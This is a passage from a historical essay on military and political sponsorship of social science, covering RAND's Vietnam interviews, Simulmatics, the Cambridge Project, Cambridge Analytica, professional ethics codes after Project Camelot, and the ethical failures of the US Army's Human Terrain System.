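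The first researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, found disciplined fighters who believed in their cause and would be hard to defeat. Leon Gouré, a political scientist who took over the project around the start of 1965, reported instead that air and artillery attacks were wearing the guerrillas down, and that villagers who came under fire often blamed the Viet Cong for attracting it. Officials who favored bombing welcomed his findings, and McNamara increased the project's budget. Konrad Kellen, whom RAND brought in afterwards, read the interviews and concluded that the guerrillas would not give in to force. In a recording used in Revisionist History's *Saigon, 1965 with Malcolm Gladwell*, Kellen remembers Gouré as "extremely partisan" for the South.

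The interviews could support both readings. Defectors had already given up, so they were likely to describe low morale, and prisoners had good reason to tell interviewers what their captors wanted to hear. An analyst could also find a quotation for almost any argument in a thirty-page transcript. RAND did study the question directly. The list of its Vietnam reports at the Online Archive of California includes one by Frank Denton on how military operations affected Viet Cong attitudes. But interviews with people who had left the fight could not show how many of those still fighting would leave if the bombing increased. The years of heavier bombing that followed were a better test, and they did not break the movement.

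RAND influenced the air war through theory as well as interviews. Rohde's Stimson Center essay mentions that RAND's social scientists supported the bombing of North Vietnam with rational choice theory, which treats an enemy as someone who weighs losses against gains. Gouré's findings fit that theory because they suggested that the enemy was feeling the losses.

### Predicting riots at home

Simulmatics meanwhile tried to sell prediction to the US government for use in American cities. After the riots of 1967, the company analyzed press and television coverage for the Kerner Commission, which President Johnson had appointed to explain the unrest. Simulmatics also hoped to forecast where riots would break out. Its techniques resembled those it had used abroad, where it had searched the news for signs of revolution.

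An analysis of past coverage is very different from a forecast, however. Riots are rare, and the conditions usually offered to explain them, such as poverty and hostility toward the police, existed in most of the cities that rioted but also in a great many that did not. Lepore calls computer-aided riot prediction a fantasy that outlived the company, because it offered cameras and data as an answer to racial inequality and police brutality.

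By the end of the decade, students were protesting against both Simulmatics and Pool. The company went bankrupt soon afterwards. Spicer writes that it had in many ways been a shell that let university scholars do military research out of public view. *History Does Not Compute*, Kramer's review of Lepore's book, repeats Lepore's description of the firm as "Cold War America's Cambridge Analytica" but stresses that it failed at the predictions it tried to sell.

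### The Cambridge Project

By then Pool had found a larger sponsor, ARPA, for a more general idea. In June 1969 the agency gave MIT a first grant of $1.51 million for the Cambridge Project, which would develop computer methods for the behavioral sciences. Pool planned it with J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had earlier worked at ARPA, and they expected about $7.6 million over five years. The student journalist David Bruck described the project in detail in *The Cambridge Project*, published in The Harvard Crimson that autumn.

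ARPA's behavioral science office had struggled since Camelot and needed a success that could not cause another diplomatic incident. A project to build tools for handling data seemed safe because nobody would have to collect data abroad. MIT also had a spare IBM computer that thirty people could use at once. ARPA was eager for Harvard to take part, partly for its prestige and partly because Pentagon scientists thought social research would become more rigorous if scholars worked in large institutes, as physicists did.

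In Cambridge the organizers described all this as basic research, but their 82-page proposal to ARPA emphasized its value to the Department of Defense more. The proposal listed studies that the project could assist, including Pool's simulation of how messages spread through a population in a political crisis and his work on interviews with Viet Cong. It also named data collections on youth movements, mass unrest, and the attitudes of peasants. Both descriptions of the project were true, as were those in the two papers SORO had written about Camelot, one for scholars and one for officers.

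The project's defenders replied that it built general tools, would accept no classified work, and would open its methods and data to competent investigators everywhere, with no special access for the sponsor. Karl Deutsch, a Harvard political scientist who planned to use the facilities for a model of how nations assimilate minorities, argued that governments' ignorance was more dangerous than anything they could learn. He expected good research to show Americans that foreign politics were harder to manipulate than they believed. Pool went further and said of the social sciences that "it is by such knowledge that men of power are humanized and civilized". Supporters would have preferred money from the National Science Foundation, but it could not fund work on this scale.

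Some students claimed that the project would connect Pentagon crisis managers directly to data banks on revolutionary movements. Bruck opposed the project but thought this was false. He gave more weight to an objection from Hayward Alker, an MIT political scientist who had helped draft the proposal. Alker doubted that open access meant much when so few organizations had the computers, money and trained staff to use the results. The Department of Defense already sponsored well over half of the government's behavioral research, so it would be best placed to apply whatever the project published. Licklider had offered the facilities to dissident students for work they considered useful, perhaps for the Black Panther Party, but Alker asked how much money the Panthers had for computing.

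Alker's objection holds up better than the defenders' reply. Openness answered one complaint about Camelot by letting anyone inspect and criticize the methods, but it did not make the tools equally useful to everyone. Bruck added that the source of the money mattered less than how the results would be used, and that a government can become more oppressive as its knowledge improves. On the other hand, a general program for analyzing tables is not inherently military. The project's main product, the Consistent System, was a set of such general statistical and data-handling programs, and scholars used it for ordinary research. Harvard never formally joined the project, though individual professors took part.

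Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment within months of the first grant, so the claim to be doing basic research soon also became a legal problem. The organizers had played down the research's military uses in Cambridge, but now had to emphasize them in Washington.

### From defense contracts to Cambridge Analytica

SCL Group sold what it called target audience analysis to military clients, including the British Ministry of Defence. The method starts by dividing a population into groups and interviewing members of each. Analysts then look for the loyalties, fears or expectations that keep a group behaving as it does, and advise on what message might change its behavior. The firm also worked on elections in several countries. Around 2013 its managers set up an American affiliate, Cambridge Analytica, with money from the investor Robert Mercer. In the 2016 presidential race, Cambridge Analytica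 worked first for Ted Cruz and then for Donald Trump.

Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica executive, gave the clearest evidence of a link between the election and defense businesses when she testified to the British House of Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport in April 2018. She said she had found documents in which a founder of SCL wrote that the British government had once subjected target audience analysis to export controls, as it does with weapons. Her testimony supports the view that the election business inherited its approach, managers and sales pitch from the defense business. It does not show that the approach worked, since governments also restrict exports of things that prove ineffective.

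The data and the predictive model had a civilian origin. In 2014 SCL contracted with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, who ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app. The app collected the pages that its users and their friends had "liked". Kogan's model used the quiz results to link likes to five personality traits, such as openness or anxiety. It then estimated the traits of friends who had not taken the quiz, and SCL matched the results to voter records. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans had used the app, and that this had exposed at least 30 million identifiable people. The app had falsely told its users that it would not collect their names, and their friends had no chance to consent.

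Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, seized the company's files and reported the outcome to the committee in October 2020. She found that most of its methods were well known and used widely available technology. The company had probably exaggerated when it advertised about 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, and some of its own staff doubted that the predictions were reliable. The investigators found no involvement by the company in the British referendum on leaving the European Union beyond early discussions about data from the UK Independence Party.

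Kogan himself gave a worse assessment, telling colleagues in 2018 that the model was six times as likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong as to get all five right. By then he had an interest in making the data look harmless, but the claim is plausible because a forecast that is only slightly informative about each trait will rarely be right about all five. Such a model could still help a campaign a little if its errors averaged out over millions of people.

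Nobody has measured whether Cambridge Analytica swayed voters, and the most relevant experiments had mixed results. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that advertisements for beauty products led to up to 50 percent more purchases when they matched the viewer's personality. Critics objected that Facebook's own software had chosen who saw which version, so the groups may have differed from the start. Persuading voters seems to be harder. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections was zero. Cambridge Analytica never published the unusually good evidence needed to support a claim that it had swung such an election.

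## What rules did professional bodies write after Camelot and Vietnam?

Between 1967 and 1971 the American associations of anthropologists, political scientists and sociologists each wrote or proposed rules on sponsors and secrecy. These bodies speak for their disciplines and set codes of ethics, but they do not license anyone to practise. None of the three told its members to refuse military money. The American Anthropological Association (AAA) went furthest, telling its members in *Principles of Professional Responsibility* (1971) to agree to "no secret research, no secret reports or debriefings of any kind". By 1990 it had dropped that sentence, and in 1995 it stopped judging complaints against anthropologists.

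### The censure of Franz Boas

The AAA had first faced the question half a century earlier, when it punished Franz Boas, the founder of academic anthropology in the United States, for a letter to The Nation. In the 1919 letter, Boas wrote that four anthropologists, whom he did not name, had spied in Central America during the First World War while pretending to do research. He said they had "prostituted science by using it as a cover" and that other countries would now distrust every visiting researcher.

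Ten days after the letter appeared, the AAA's council voted to censure Boas, and he lost his seat on it. According to the anthropologist David Price's article *Anthropologists as Spies* (The Nation, 2000), three of the four men the letter referred to voted for the censure. The fourth, John Mason, later apologized to Boas in writing, explaining that he had spied out of patriotic duty.

Boas was right about at least one of them, the archaeologist Samuel Lothrop. FBI files that Price obtained show that Lothrop worked for Naval Intelligence during the war. He went back to spying in 1940, this time for the FBI in Peru, again with archaeology as his cover. He warned his superiors that this cover was "wearing thin", because someone would eventually ask why an archaeologist spent most of his time in towns asking questions.

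Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from the censure. Price (2001), in *The Shameful Business*, published a 1951 letter by Leslie Spier, who had attended the meeting. Spier took Boas's side and blamed the vote on personal enemies and the patriotism of the day. Yet he concluded that the American Anthropological Association (AAA) should stay out of members' activities that did not directly affect it. Others concluded that it should have condemned the spies. The membership eventually came to agree with Boas and rescinded the censure in the AAA's *Uncensoring Franz Boas* (2005).

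In the AAA's next rule, a 1948 resolution, its council urged sponsors to let scholars publish without censorship, provided that the scholars protected the interests of the people they studied. If a sponsor did not want its name on the results, it was to let the scholar publish them elsewhere without naming it. Anthropologists could therefore accept a hidden sponsor in order to publish, a practice they regarded as misconduct by 1971.

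### The Beals report and the 1967 statement

Project Camelot raised the matter again, and in November 1965 the AAA's fellows, its professional members, called for an investigation. Ralph Beals of the University of California, Los Angeles, led it with a $21,750 grant from a private foundation. He spent eight months on his report, travelled to Latin America, questioned officials in Washington and drew on the experience of about 500 anthropologists.

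*Anthropologists' Debate* (Nelson, 1966) reports that Beals told the annual meeting a year later that intelligence agents, particularly from the CIA, had posed as anthropologists. He said that some real anthropologists also worked for the agencies, either directly or through foundations with questionable sources of income. He said that obscure foundations had approached younger scholars who were short of money, and that the scholars discovered only later that they were supposed to supply intelligence. Beals also warned that private organizations were taking on very large studies like Camelot wherever the US ambassador and the host country would accept them, and were luring inexperienced young people with extravagant salaries.

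Beals stated his findings "with considerable confidence", but he based them on reports from the field that outsiders could not easily check. In *The Committee on Ethics*, a history in the AAA's ethics handbook, Hill notes that some later writers consider the stories of clandestine anthropology around Camelot a myth. But the CIA did have an interest in anthropologists. The Nation reported that in the early 1950s the AAA's board secretly let the agency help compile a directory of members, with their languages and regions of expertise, and keep a copy.

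In March 1967 the fellows of the American Anthropological Association adopted a Statement on Problems of Anthropological Research and Ethics. They wrote that "constraint, deception, and secrecy have no place in science," and that universities and scholars should stay out of clandestine intelligence work and never use the title of anthropologist as cover for it.

The other provisions were milder. The fellows deplored "unnecessary" classification of research reports but did not object to all classification. They warned that Defense Department sponsorship might create "an extra hazard" in the field, but did not ask anyone to turn it down. Anthropologists had to reveal their sponsor only "when queried" by the host country or the people they studied. Universities were to refuse work unrelated to their normal functions unless Congress declared war, which it never did over Vietnam.

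In 1967 the fellows feared that State Department officials might stop their research at least as much as they feared that officers might use it. They saw "a dangerous potential for censorship" in the department's new council for reviewing foreign research, and they thanked Representative Dante Fascell, who had chaired the gentle House hearings on Camelot, for his interest in the social sciences.

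### The Thailand papers

A hard case for the statement arose on 30 March 1970, when a student antiwar group gave Eric Wolf and Joseph Jorgensen copies of papers taken from an anthropologist's files at a California university. Wolf chaired the AAA's new ethics committee, and Jorgensen was a member. They described the papers that November in The New York Review of Books.

The papers showed social scientists advising US agencies that were helping the Thai government fight a communist insurgency, and contained little about spies. One was a December 1967 proposal to ARPA from the American Institutes for Research, a private institute in Pittsburgh. The institute asked for and received more than a million dollars to find out which economic, social and political programs made villages less open to the insurgents. It would compare communities that had such programs with communities without them.

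A theoretical passage in the proposal explained how circumstances change the strength of an incentive. In its example, the government offers villagers food in return for certain services. If the offer has worked well in the past, larger local harvests will probably weaken it. If it has had little effect, someone could strengthen it "by burning the crops". The institute was illustrating a theory and was not planning to burn crops, but it had presented feeding villagers and starving them as equivalent ways to adjust their behavior. The institute also hoped to apply its findings to "disadvantaged sub-cultures" in the United States.

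Wolf and Jorgensen added a case from Chiang Mai in northern Thailand, where a research center was building a data bank on the hill tribes. In January 1970 it invited scholars to a meeting that Thai police and intelligence agencies also attended. The organizers circulated a sample card for recording a village. Its nineteen entries included the map coordinates, the names of the headman and other influential people, and the weapons on hand. Anthropologists usually conceal such details to protect the people who confide in them.

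Wolf wrote privately to the four anthropologists named most often in the papers and asked them to explain, but he had already concluded that the papers contradicted the AAA's resolutions "in spirit and in letter" and enclosed a statement saying so. On 2 May the whole ethics committee told the board that anthropologists were being drawn into "the manipulation of people on a giant scale". The board reprimanded Wolf and Jorgensen for going beyond the committee's task, and both resigned. Hill writes that they publicly condemned the Thailand specialists without first informing them, but Wolf and Jorgensen maintain that they protected the names and that the students published them.

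The accused scholars replied that none of their work was secret and that they had tried to teach the agencies to help the villages instead of harming them. In November 1970 the board asked Margaret Mead, the best-known anthropologist in the country, to lead a committee of three. After going through 6,000 pages of documents, Mead's committee thought it "very likely" that American military and intelligence units had instigated secret work among the Thai, but found no conclusive evidence of it. It cleared every civilian AAA member of breaking the 1967 rules and found that some members of the ethics committee had behaved unethically by making unproven charges. At the 1971 annual meeting, the members overwhelmingly rejected the report as a whitewash.

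Mead's committee may well have applied the 1967 statement correctly. The fellows had aimed it at spies and false identities, and the Thailand specialists had worked under their own names. But their critics were angry that scholars were helping a government control its villagers, and the statement had no clear rule against that.

### A strict rule and its removal

The AAA's council had adopted the stricter Principles of Professional Responsibility in May 1971, some months before the vote on Mead's report. Under these principles, an anthropologist's "paramount responsibility" was to the people studied, who "must come first" in any conflict of interest. Researchers had to disclose the aims and sponsor of all their work, even if no one asked. Any report they gave a sponsor also had to be available to the public and, where practicable, to the population concerned. Before accepting money, they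 were to consider the sponsor's purposes in light of its past behavior.

These rules would have prohibited a classified study of Thai villages, but not necessarily an open one. An anthropologist who published the village cards from Chiang Mai would have followed the rule on open reports while also giving the police the villages' coordinates. Only the duty to put the villagers first could prevent that, and the AAA left each anthropologist to decide what that duty required.

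Professional bodies had few chances to test the rules. According to Rohde's Stimson Center essay, Congress cut the Pentagon's budget for social research on foreign affairs to $3.3 million in 1969 and to almost nothing in the following years. The AAA adopted a formal grievance procedure in 1973, but its ethics committee received only three to six cases a year, and according to Hill, the most common complaint was plagiarism.

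By 1990 the AAA had replaced its ban on secret reports with a rule that anthropologists were "under no professional obligation" to report to government officials unless they had agreed to do so in their terms of employment. Scholars could decline to write secret reports but were no longer forbidden to write them. Price dates most of the change to a 1984 revision, but the AAA's own text as amended to November 1986 still contains the ban, so the AAA probably removed it between then and 1990.

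The anthropologist Gerald Berreman called the new approach "Reaganethics" because it moved responsibility from the association to the individual, as deregulation had done elsewhere. Laura Nader, another anthropologist, thought its purpose was to protect academic careers. The approach also changed because more anthropologists now worked for companies and government agencies, which often owned the data and kept them confidential. An anthropologist who studied a factory for its managers and reported only to them broke the 1971 rule, just as one who wrote a secret report for an army did.

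A commission then reconsidered the whole code. The American Anthropological Association's *Final Report of the Commission to Review the AAA Statements on Ethics* recommended that the same duties apply whoever pays for the research. The commission kept the duties to do no harm, to disclose fully and to obtain informed consent. It dropped a duty to "promote" the welfare of the people studied, reasoning that communities disagree about their own interests and that some groups, such as drug cartels, do not deserve the help. In 1995 the board accepted the commission's advice to stop judging complaints and teach ethics instead. The American Anthropological Association (1998) later approved a code that requires openness about a study's purpose and funding but has no general bar on secret research.

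### Political scientists and sociologists

The American Political Science Association (APSA) began work on its rules after a scandal of its own. In February 1967 its president asked a committee to investigate allegations that its executive director and its treasurer had been involved with the CIA through another organization. The committee cleared both men of breaking any policy. Gabriel Almond, who had defended Camelot, sat on that committee, and Harry Eckstein, whose theory of revolution Camelot's planners had used, was on the executive committee that accepted its findings.

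A second committee took up the general problem and proposed twenty-one rules in the American Political Science Association's *Ethical Problems of Academic Political Scientists* (1968). The committee considered money from a university's own investments the least likely to corrupt research, followed by money from large private foundations and then from agencies for basic research, such as the National Science Foundation. It trusted an agency less the more specific its mission was, especially if the agency dealt with politically sensitive issues.

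Under the proposed rules, government grants would pay only for unclassified research. Scholars would disclose their sponsors when they published and would never use research as cover for intelligence work. For contracts, the committee endorsed guidelines that twenty-one federal agencies had adopted in December 1967. Those guidelines let an agency classify a contract study when it saw a need, and let the university decide whether to take the work.

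The guidelines also allowed for opinion surveys in which people would answer differently if they knew who was paying. The agencies thought it "doubly important" then to inform the host government, local researchers or both. A villager's government might therefore know that a foreign defense ministry was funding the survey while the villager did not. This arrangement falls short of informed consent, and it could also expose people to authorities they had reason to fear. It matters more for research on values than the rules on classification do, because surveys are one of the main methods of that research.

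The American Sociological Association put a code into effect in 1971. Sociologists had to name all their financial backers in their publications, publicly correct any sponsor's distortion of their findings, and withdraw from work that would break the code. They could not use their research role as cover for collecting information for other purposes.

| | Anthropology, 1971 | Anthropology, 1998 | Political science, 1968 proposals | Sociology, 1971 |
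|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to those studied | Their interests come first | Primary duty, including to avoid harm | Respect their rights; no deception | Protect them from harm; keep confidences |
| Disclosure of sponsor | In all research | In all research | In publications; some private donors may stay anonymous | In publications |
| Secret research | Forbidden | No general bar | Forbidden under government grants, possible under contracts | No general bar |
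| Enforcement | Grievance procedure from 1973 | None; education only | Mainly advisory opinions | Committee advises on the code's meaning |

### The case for leaving it to conscience

Rohde argues in her Stimson Center essay that the associations took up the ethics of military sponsorship but "never settled" it. They wanted to protect scholars' autonomy, so they drew no firm line between scholars and security agencies and left each researcher to judge whether a sponsor's goals were acceptable. She is right about sponsorship, but the AAA did draw a firm line on secrecy. For at least fifteen years it barred secret research, whether the sponsor was military or civilian. Camelot was unclassified, so this rule would not have stopped it.

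The associations had good reasons for restraint in enforcing their rules. APSA's committee pointed out that political scientists need no license, that an association cannot subpoena witnesses, and that people would use hearings to pursue private grudges. An anthropologist expelled by the AAA can keep working, unlike a doctor who loses a license. The AAA also had no authority over anthropologists who never joined, and Hill adds that it risked lawsuits if it denounced anyone. The 1990s commission found that no ethics case had ever reached a final hearing. It argued that an association able to investigate only a few complaints seems to approve of whatever it doesn't investigate.

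The AAA's own record as a judge supports this view. Hill knew of only one definitive sanction against a member, the censure of Boas. In the Thailand affair, the board reprimanded the two scholars who raised the alarm but nobody who had worked on counterinsurgency. In 2005, members voted 846 to 338 to rescind the report of a later inquiry into research among the Yanomami of the Amazon, according to Inside Higher Ed.

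Academic freedom is another reason not to ban military funding, since an association that can forbid it can also forbid any other funding that most of its members dislike. In 1919, Boas held the unpopular opinion. Defense work also varies. An anthropologist who teaches officers about a country's customs may have the same sponsor as one who records weapons in its villages, so a rule about sponsors would treat them alike.

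Individual conscience is a weak safeguard when a career depends on the sponsor's goodwill. Wolf and Jorgensen describe an anthropologist who refused to hand over field data on Thai hill villages after learning what officials wanted them for. The anthropologist said that colleagues who understood the political uses of their data supplied them anyway, because the Thai government would otherwise have closed the region to their research. This is one person's story, told by two sympathetic writers, but the pressure it describes is easy to believe. The villagers bore most of the risk, but they had no vote in the AAA and little chance of learning what anyone had written about them.

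An association can condemn a kind of work without putting anyone on trial, and a clear rule gives a junior researcher something to cite when refusing a sponsor. By 2000 the AAA offered little condemnation and little that a researcher could cite. The chair of its ethics committee, Joe Watkins, told Price that if an anthropologist were caught spying, the association would neither investigate nor reprimand the person. The associations were right not to act as courts, but they could have given up hearings without giving up the rule against secret research. The AAA could have kept the rule for government work and made an exception for ordinary commercial confidentiality.

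Universities had more power than the associations, because the contracts went through them. APSA's committee proposed that a university refuse any money whose purpose or sponsor it could not disclose. But universities could control only the work done under their own name. After American University dropped SORO, the office's staff moved to the American Institutes for Research, a private institute that held the Thailand contract.

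## What went wrong with the Human Terrain System?

By 2006 the American Anthropological Association (AAA) had no general ban on secret research and no procedure for judging its members. That year the US Army began the Human Terrain System (HTS), which placed civilian social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan to study local people. The program ran until 2014 and cost more than $725 million. Much of the money went to people who could not do the job, a problem the Army eventually corrected in part. The Army never solved the problem with the program's design, which had researchers question villagers in the company of armed soldiers and then give the answers to officers who were also planning attacks.

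### From a database to a team

HTS grew out of Cultural Preparation of the Environment, a laptop database meant to inform officers in Iraq about local society. Officers had little time for another database and wanted a person who could explain the place. The Pentagon's organisation for defeating roadside bombs then funded five teams, three for Iraq and two for Afghanistan (Human Terrain System briefing, 2011). The trial cost 20 million dollars (Green, *Turnaround*, 2015). Clifton Green was a personnel manager in the program and defends it, which lends some credibility to his long list of its failures.

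The program's own definition of human terrain, quoted by Major Grant Fawcett in *Cultural Understanding in Counterinsurgency* (2009), covered a population's "ideology and belief systems" as well as its security, economy, organizations and authority figures. The planners wanted each piece of information tied to a place, a date and a set of relationships so that officers could map it. *Mapping Afghanistan's Human Terrain* (Case, 2010), an Army news story, defined the term more simply as the local population's beliefs, values and social interactions. Teams learned to use software called the MAP-HT Toolkit, which was designed to store and map what they found.

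The idea had a precedent in Vietnam. Fawcett cites a 2006 article in which early advocates of HTS presented it as "A CORDS for the 21st Century". CORDS was the American pacification program that ran the Hamlet Evaluation System, whose grades barely correlated with villagers' views.

The first team joined a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers in Afghanistan's Khost province on 7 February 2007, according to Sims's *The Human Terrain System* (2015). It had five members, some military and some civilian. A later description on the program's website, quoted in Buzzsaw's *How the Human Terrain System challenges tenets of anthropology* (2011), lists nine members: a leader, two social scientists, three research managers and three human terrain analysts. Team members trained for about four and a half months at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Times Higher Education's *The support troops are getting flak* (2009)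 describes one part of this training, a three-day course in ethnographic theory for some twenty soldiers, diplomats, Iraqi expatriates and civilian social scientists.

Commanders liked the first teams, and within a year the Army wanted 26, at a cost of more than $100 million a year. By December 2009 there were 27 teams, 21 of them in Iraq. The program then had 417 employees, including trainees and office staff, and 49 held doctorates, according to the blog Circling the Lion's Den (2009). HTS later peaked at 31 teams in Afghanistan.

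The Army could not find enough qualified people this quickly. Green writes that managers hired many employees without an interview and paid deployed team members $250,000 to $400,000 a year. Some lacked basic research skills, and supervisors sometimes thought the analysts were fit only to wash vehicles. Employees regularly claimed to work more than twelve hours a day, seven days a week. In 2009 the Army converted the teams from contractors to government employees, and over a third of the deployed workforce quit. Congress withheld tens of millions of dollars and ordered an outside assessment. Vanden Brook (2016) reported in USA Today that the documented abuses also included racism and sexual harassment (*Army Set to Expand Program (HTS) it Claims it Killed*).

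A new director took over in mid-2010 and introduced written rules, stricter hiring and timesheet checks. Team leaders' pay fell by about half between 2008 and 2014. In 2014 Army auditors found that the program complied with regulations. Green estimates that mismanagement had by then wasted hundreds of millions of dollars. His evidence that administration improved is persuasive, but the administrative changes did nothing for the villagers being interviewed.

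### In the villages

The research usually began with something the brigade wanted to know. According to a list of duties published by Privacy SOS, the team's social scientist turned this into "operationally directed" research, chose the methods, and wrote interview questions or a survey. The team then went out with a patrol. Pacific Standard's *Social Scientists Under Fire*, whose reporter accompanied troops in the Afghan district of Baraki Barak, describes such a mission as a long walk through a quiet village, with a few conversations, many notes and some photographs.

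Teams asked about people's attitudes and daily lives, and about subjects in the program's definition, such as who held authority and whether people felt safe. The answers went directly to the brigade's staff, and the program was meant to preserve them for the next units. Sims explains that the Army already had civil affairs teams, which assessed and managed projects such as repairs and farming schemes, and psychological operations teams, which delivered messages to the population. A human terrain team was instead supposed to understand the population, and it could influence everything the brigade planned.

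The teams did not always keep to research. A photograph printed with Green's article shows a team member in Kandahar talking to an Afghan man. According to the caption, the visit was meant to discourage local people from hiding contraband for the Taliban. The team member was therefore trying to persuade people on behalf of one side in a war, and the man would have had trouble telling this apart from a research interview.

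Three of the program's social scientists died. Two political scientists, Michael Bhatia in Afghanistan and Nicole Suveges in Iraq, were killed within a seven-week period in 2008 (*Anthropologists Launch 'Human Terrain' Probe*, 2008). That November, an Afghan man set Paula Loyd on fire while she was talking to him about the price of fuel, and she died two months later. A teammate shot and killed the attacker, who had already been restrained, and later pleaded guilty to manslaughter. It is much harder to find out whether insurgents punished villagers for talking to a team.

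### The pledge and the board's five grounds

Anthropologists began to object soon after the first team deployed. In March 2007 the board of the Society for Applied Anthropology refused to distribute a recruiting advertisement for HTS. Its members were almost equally divided, according to SfAA (2007).

In August a group of scholars founded the Network of Concerned Anthropologists, which then circulated a Pledge of Non-participation in Counter-insurgency. The Third Estate Sunday Review's *Cultural Operations Research Human Terrain* (2007) reprints the text. Signers declared that anthropologists should not contribute to counterinsurgency in Iraq or related theaters of the "war on terror", or give American forces direct help in combat. Under the pledge, such help included tactical advice, interrogation and torture. Hundreds of anthropologists and others had signed by late that year, according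 to the American Ethnological Society.

The pledge covered work based on its purpose, so it applied to an anthropologist who advised a brigade from an office in Kansas, whereas the AAA's code mainly concerned how researchers treat the people they study. The pledge bound only those who chose to sign it, so it avoided the association's old difficulty with hearings and evidence but could do little about anyone who wanted the job.

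The AAA's executive board issued its own statement on 31 October. The American Anthropological Association (2007) gave five grounds for disapproving of HTS:

1. Anthropologists in a war zone could not always distinguish themselves from soldiers, so they could not reliably disclose who they were and what they were doing.
2. Their duties to the military unit might conflict with their duty not to harm the people they studied.
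3. People in a war zone could not easily give free and informed consent, or refuse it.
4. Commanders could use the information to select people for attack, either soon or much later.
5. The program would lead people elsewhere to associate all anthropologists with the US military, which could endanger researchers who had nothing to do with it and the people they studied.

The board concluded that HTS was likely to lead anthropologists to violate the code. It called the program "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise" but did not forbid members to join.

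A commission that the AAA had created in 2005 to study work for security agencies had sent the board a draft twelve days earlier. Four of the draft's five grounds closely resemble the board's, and the other concerned secrecy. Units often classified their movements, which made it hard for anthropologists to publish what they learned, and the commission considered this a violation of scholarly ethics. It cited sections of the code for its points on consent and harm but none for this one. The board did not explain why it left secrecy out of its list, but the AAA had given up its clear rule on the subject years before, which may be the reason.

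Defenders of the program found a weakness in the statement's conclusion, where the board described the Iraq War as "widely recognized as a denial of human rights". CNAS's *Anthro vs. the Army* (2007) argued that opposition to the war had driven the association's judgment. A few days after the board's statement, the commission itself warned that ethical judgments of military work should not depend on whether anthropologists approved of a particular war. The board would have done better to omit the sentence, because its objections to the program did not depend on the war being unjust. A villager questioned beside an armed patrol would find it just as hard to refuse in a just war.

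### Why consent failed

The commission noted that team members did no covert work and were open with local communities about their affiliation. Hugo Nutini, by contrast, lied to Chilean scholars about who was paying for Project Camelot. Disclosing the sponsor is only one part of informed consent, though.

The freedom to refuse an interview was harder to ensure. In memos printed with the American Anthropological Association's *Final Report* (2007), the commission pointed out that some team members carried weapons or travelled with an armed convoy. Those who wore uniforms would look like soldiers to the people they questioned. A villager could reasonably fear that silence would look like sympathy for the insurgents. Even if the researcher intended no threat and said the interview was voluntary, the villager still had to take the armed escort into account.

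Researchers also could not properly explain the risks to the people they interviewed. A researcher on patrol might not know which officers would read the interview notes, what other information the officers would combine them with, or what they would do as a result. A truthful explanation would have had to include the possibility that the information would help soldiers find and kill someone.

Armed soldiers did not silence everyone. Sims describes a patrol in Helmand in 2011 that included an HTS member and crossed a wheat field to avoid bombs hidden on the paths. An angry Afghan man shouted that the British soldiers had wanted farmers to grow wheat instead of poppies and were now walking through their fields. But shouting at a patrol is different from agreeing to an interview, and one man's willingness to speak is little evidence of whether his neighbours felt free to stay silent.

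### Why the answers could reach targeteers

Ordinary social facts can serve both peaceful and violent purposes in a counterinsurgency. The first team in Khost noticed that a land dispute was letting the Taliban bully parts of a major tribe. In *Army Enlists Anthropology in War Zones*, New York Times reporter David Rohde (2007) writes that officers praised this kind of insight. A commander who knew about the dispute could help settle it, but could also work out which families were under Taliban pressure and send soldiers to search their houses.

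The officers responsible for the first option served on the same brigade staff as those responsible for the second, so a team could not give its findings to one group and withhold them from the other. The commission worried in particular about names and other personal details, which teams collected where targeting was "a very real possibility". It saw no reliable distinction on such a battlefield between the people studied and the communities targeted.

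The program's place in the Army further weakened that distinction. The intelligence staff of the Army's training command oversaw HTS, and the Army's military intelligence bulletin devoted an issue to it, which the Federation of American Scientists made public as *Military Intelligence and the Human Terrain System*. The sociologist Paul Joseph lists the blurred line between "information" and "intelligence" among the main ethical concerns. A team had no control over its notes once the staff had them, even though, as supporters could point out, it intended to supply general knowledge of society and leave the search for individuals to others.

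Neither the board nor the commission identified anyone soldiers had killed because of an HTS interview. Their argument was about a risk that the researcher could not remove. Much of the relevant evidence would have been classified, so the absence of a known case is weak evidence that none occurred.

### The two commission reports

The commission's first report came out on 4 November 2007, four days after the board's statement. The commission's members included both critics of military work, such as the anthropologist David Price, and anthropologists employed by Marine Corps intelligence and a national laboratory. They rejected both a blanket ban on work for security agencies and a blanket endorsement of it. They asked anthropologists to judge each role by what it involved, who employed them, whom they studied, and what they concealed from whom.

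Using these distinctions, the commission judged jobs with the same sponsor differently. An anthropologist could teach soldiers about Iraqi culture if the teaching followed the code. Another could study the Army's organisation, with the consent of the people inside it and some attention to limits on publication. The commission also imagined an anthropologist who helps special forces deliver medical supplies in northern Afghanistan but may not publish an account of it. In that case, the information is kept from other scholars, not from the villagers. The commission worried most about anthropologists doing original fieldwork for a security agency while concealing both the sponsor and the results from the people they studied.

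Military informants told the commission that a small but significant share of their academic consultants asked not to be identified. The commission suggested restoring the 1971 code's language on secrecy. It also noticed that agencies were recruiting anthropologists to help build "predictive" models and simulations for policymakers. The members thought it was unclear how the code or the rules on human subjects applied to these models, which could affect people's lives.

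The first report barely discussed HTS in its main text because the commission had not studied the program closely. One of its examples was a job with HTS. The report concluded that the work was unlikely to accord with the code and that an anthropologist should decline the job unless the program fully met the ethical requirements.

The commission examined HTS itself in its second report, in December 2009. Its new chair, Robert Albro, told ASIS's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010) that members had conducted dozens of interviews with current and former participants in the program. They found that HTS was trying to be a research effort, a source of intelligence and a tool of counterinsurgency at once, and that nobody could reconcile these aims within the AAA's code. The report attributed the trouble to the conditions of the work. Military missions determined the research, no outside body reviewed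 it, and researchers collected data in a war, as part of counterinsurgency, where people might feel coerced. Under these conditions, the commission wrote in a passage quoted by Time, the work "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology".

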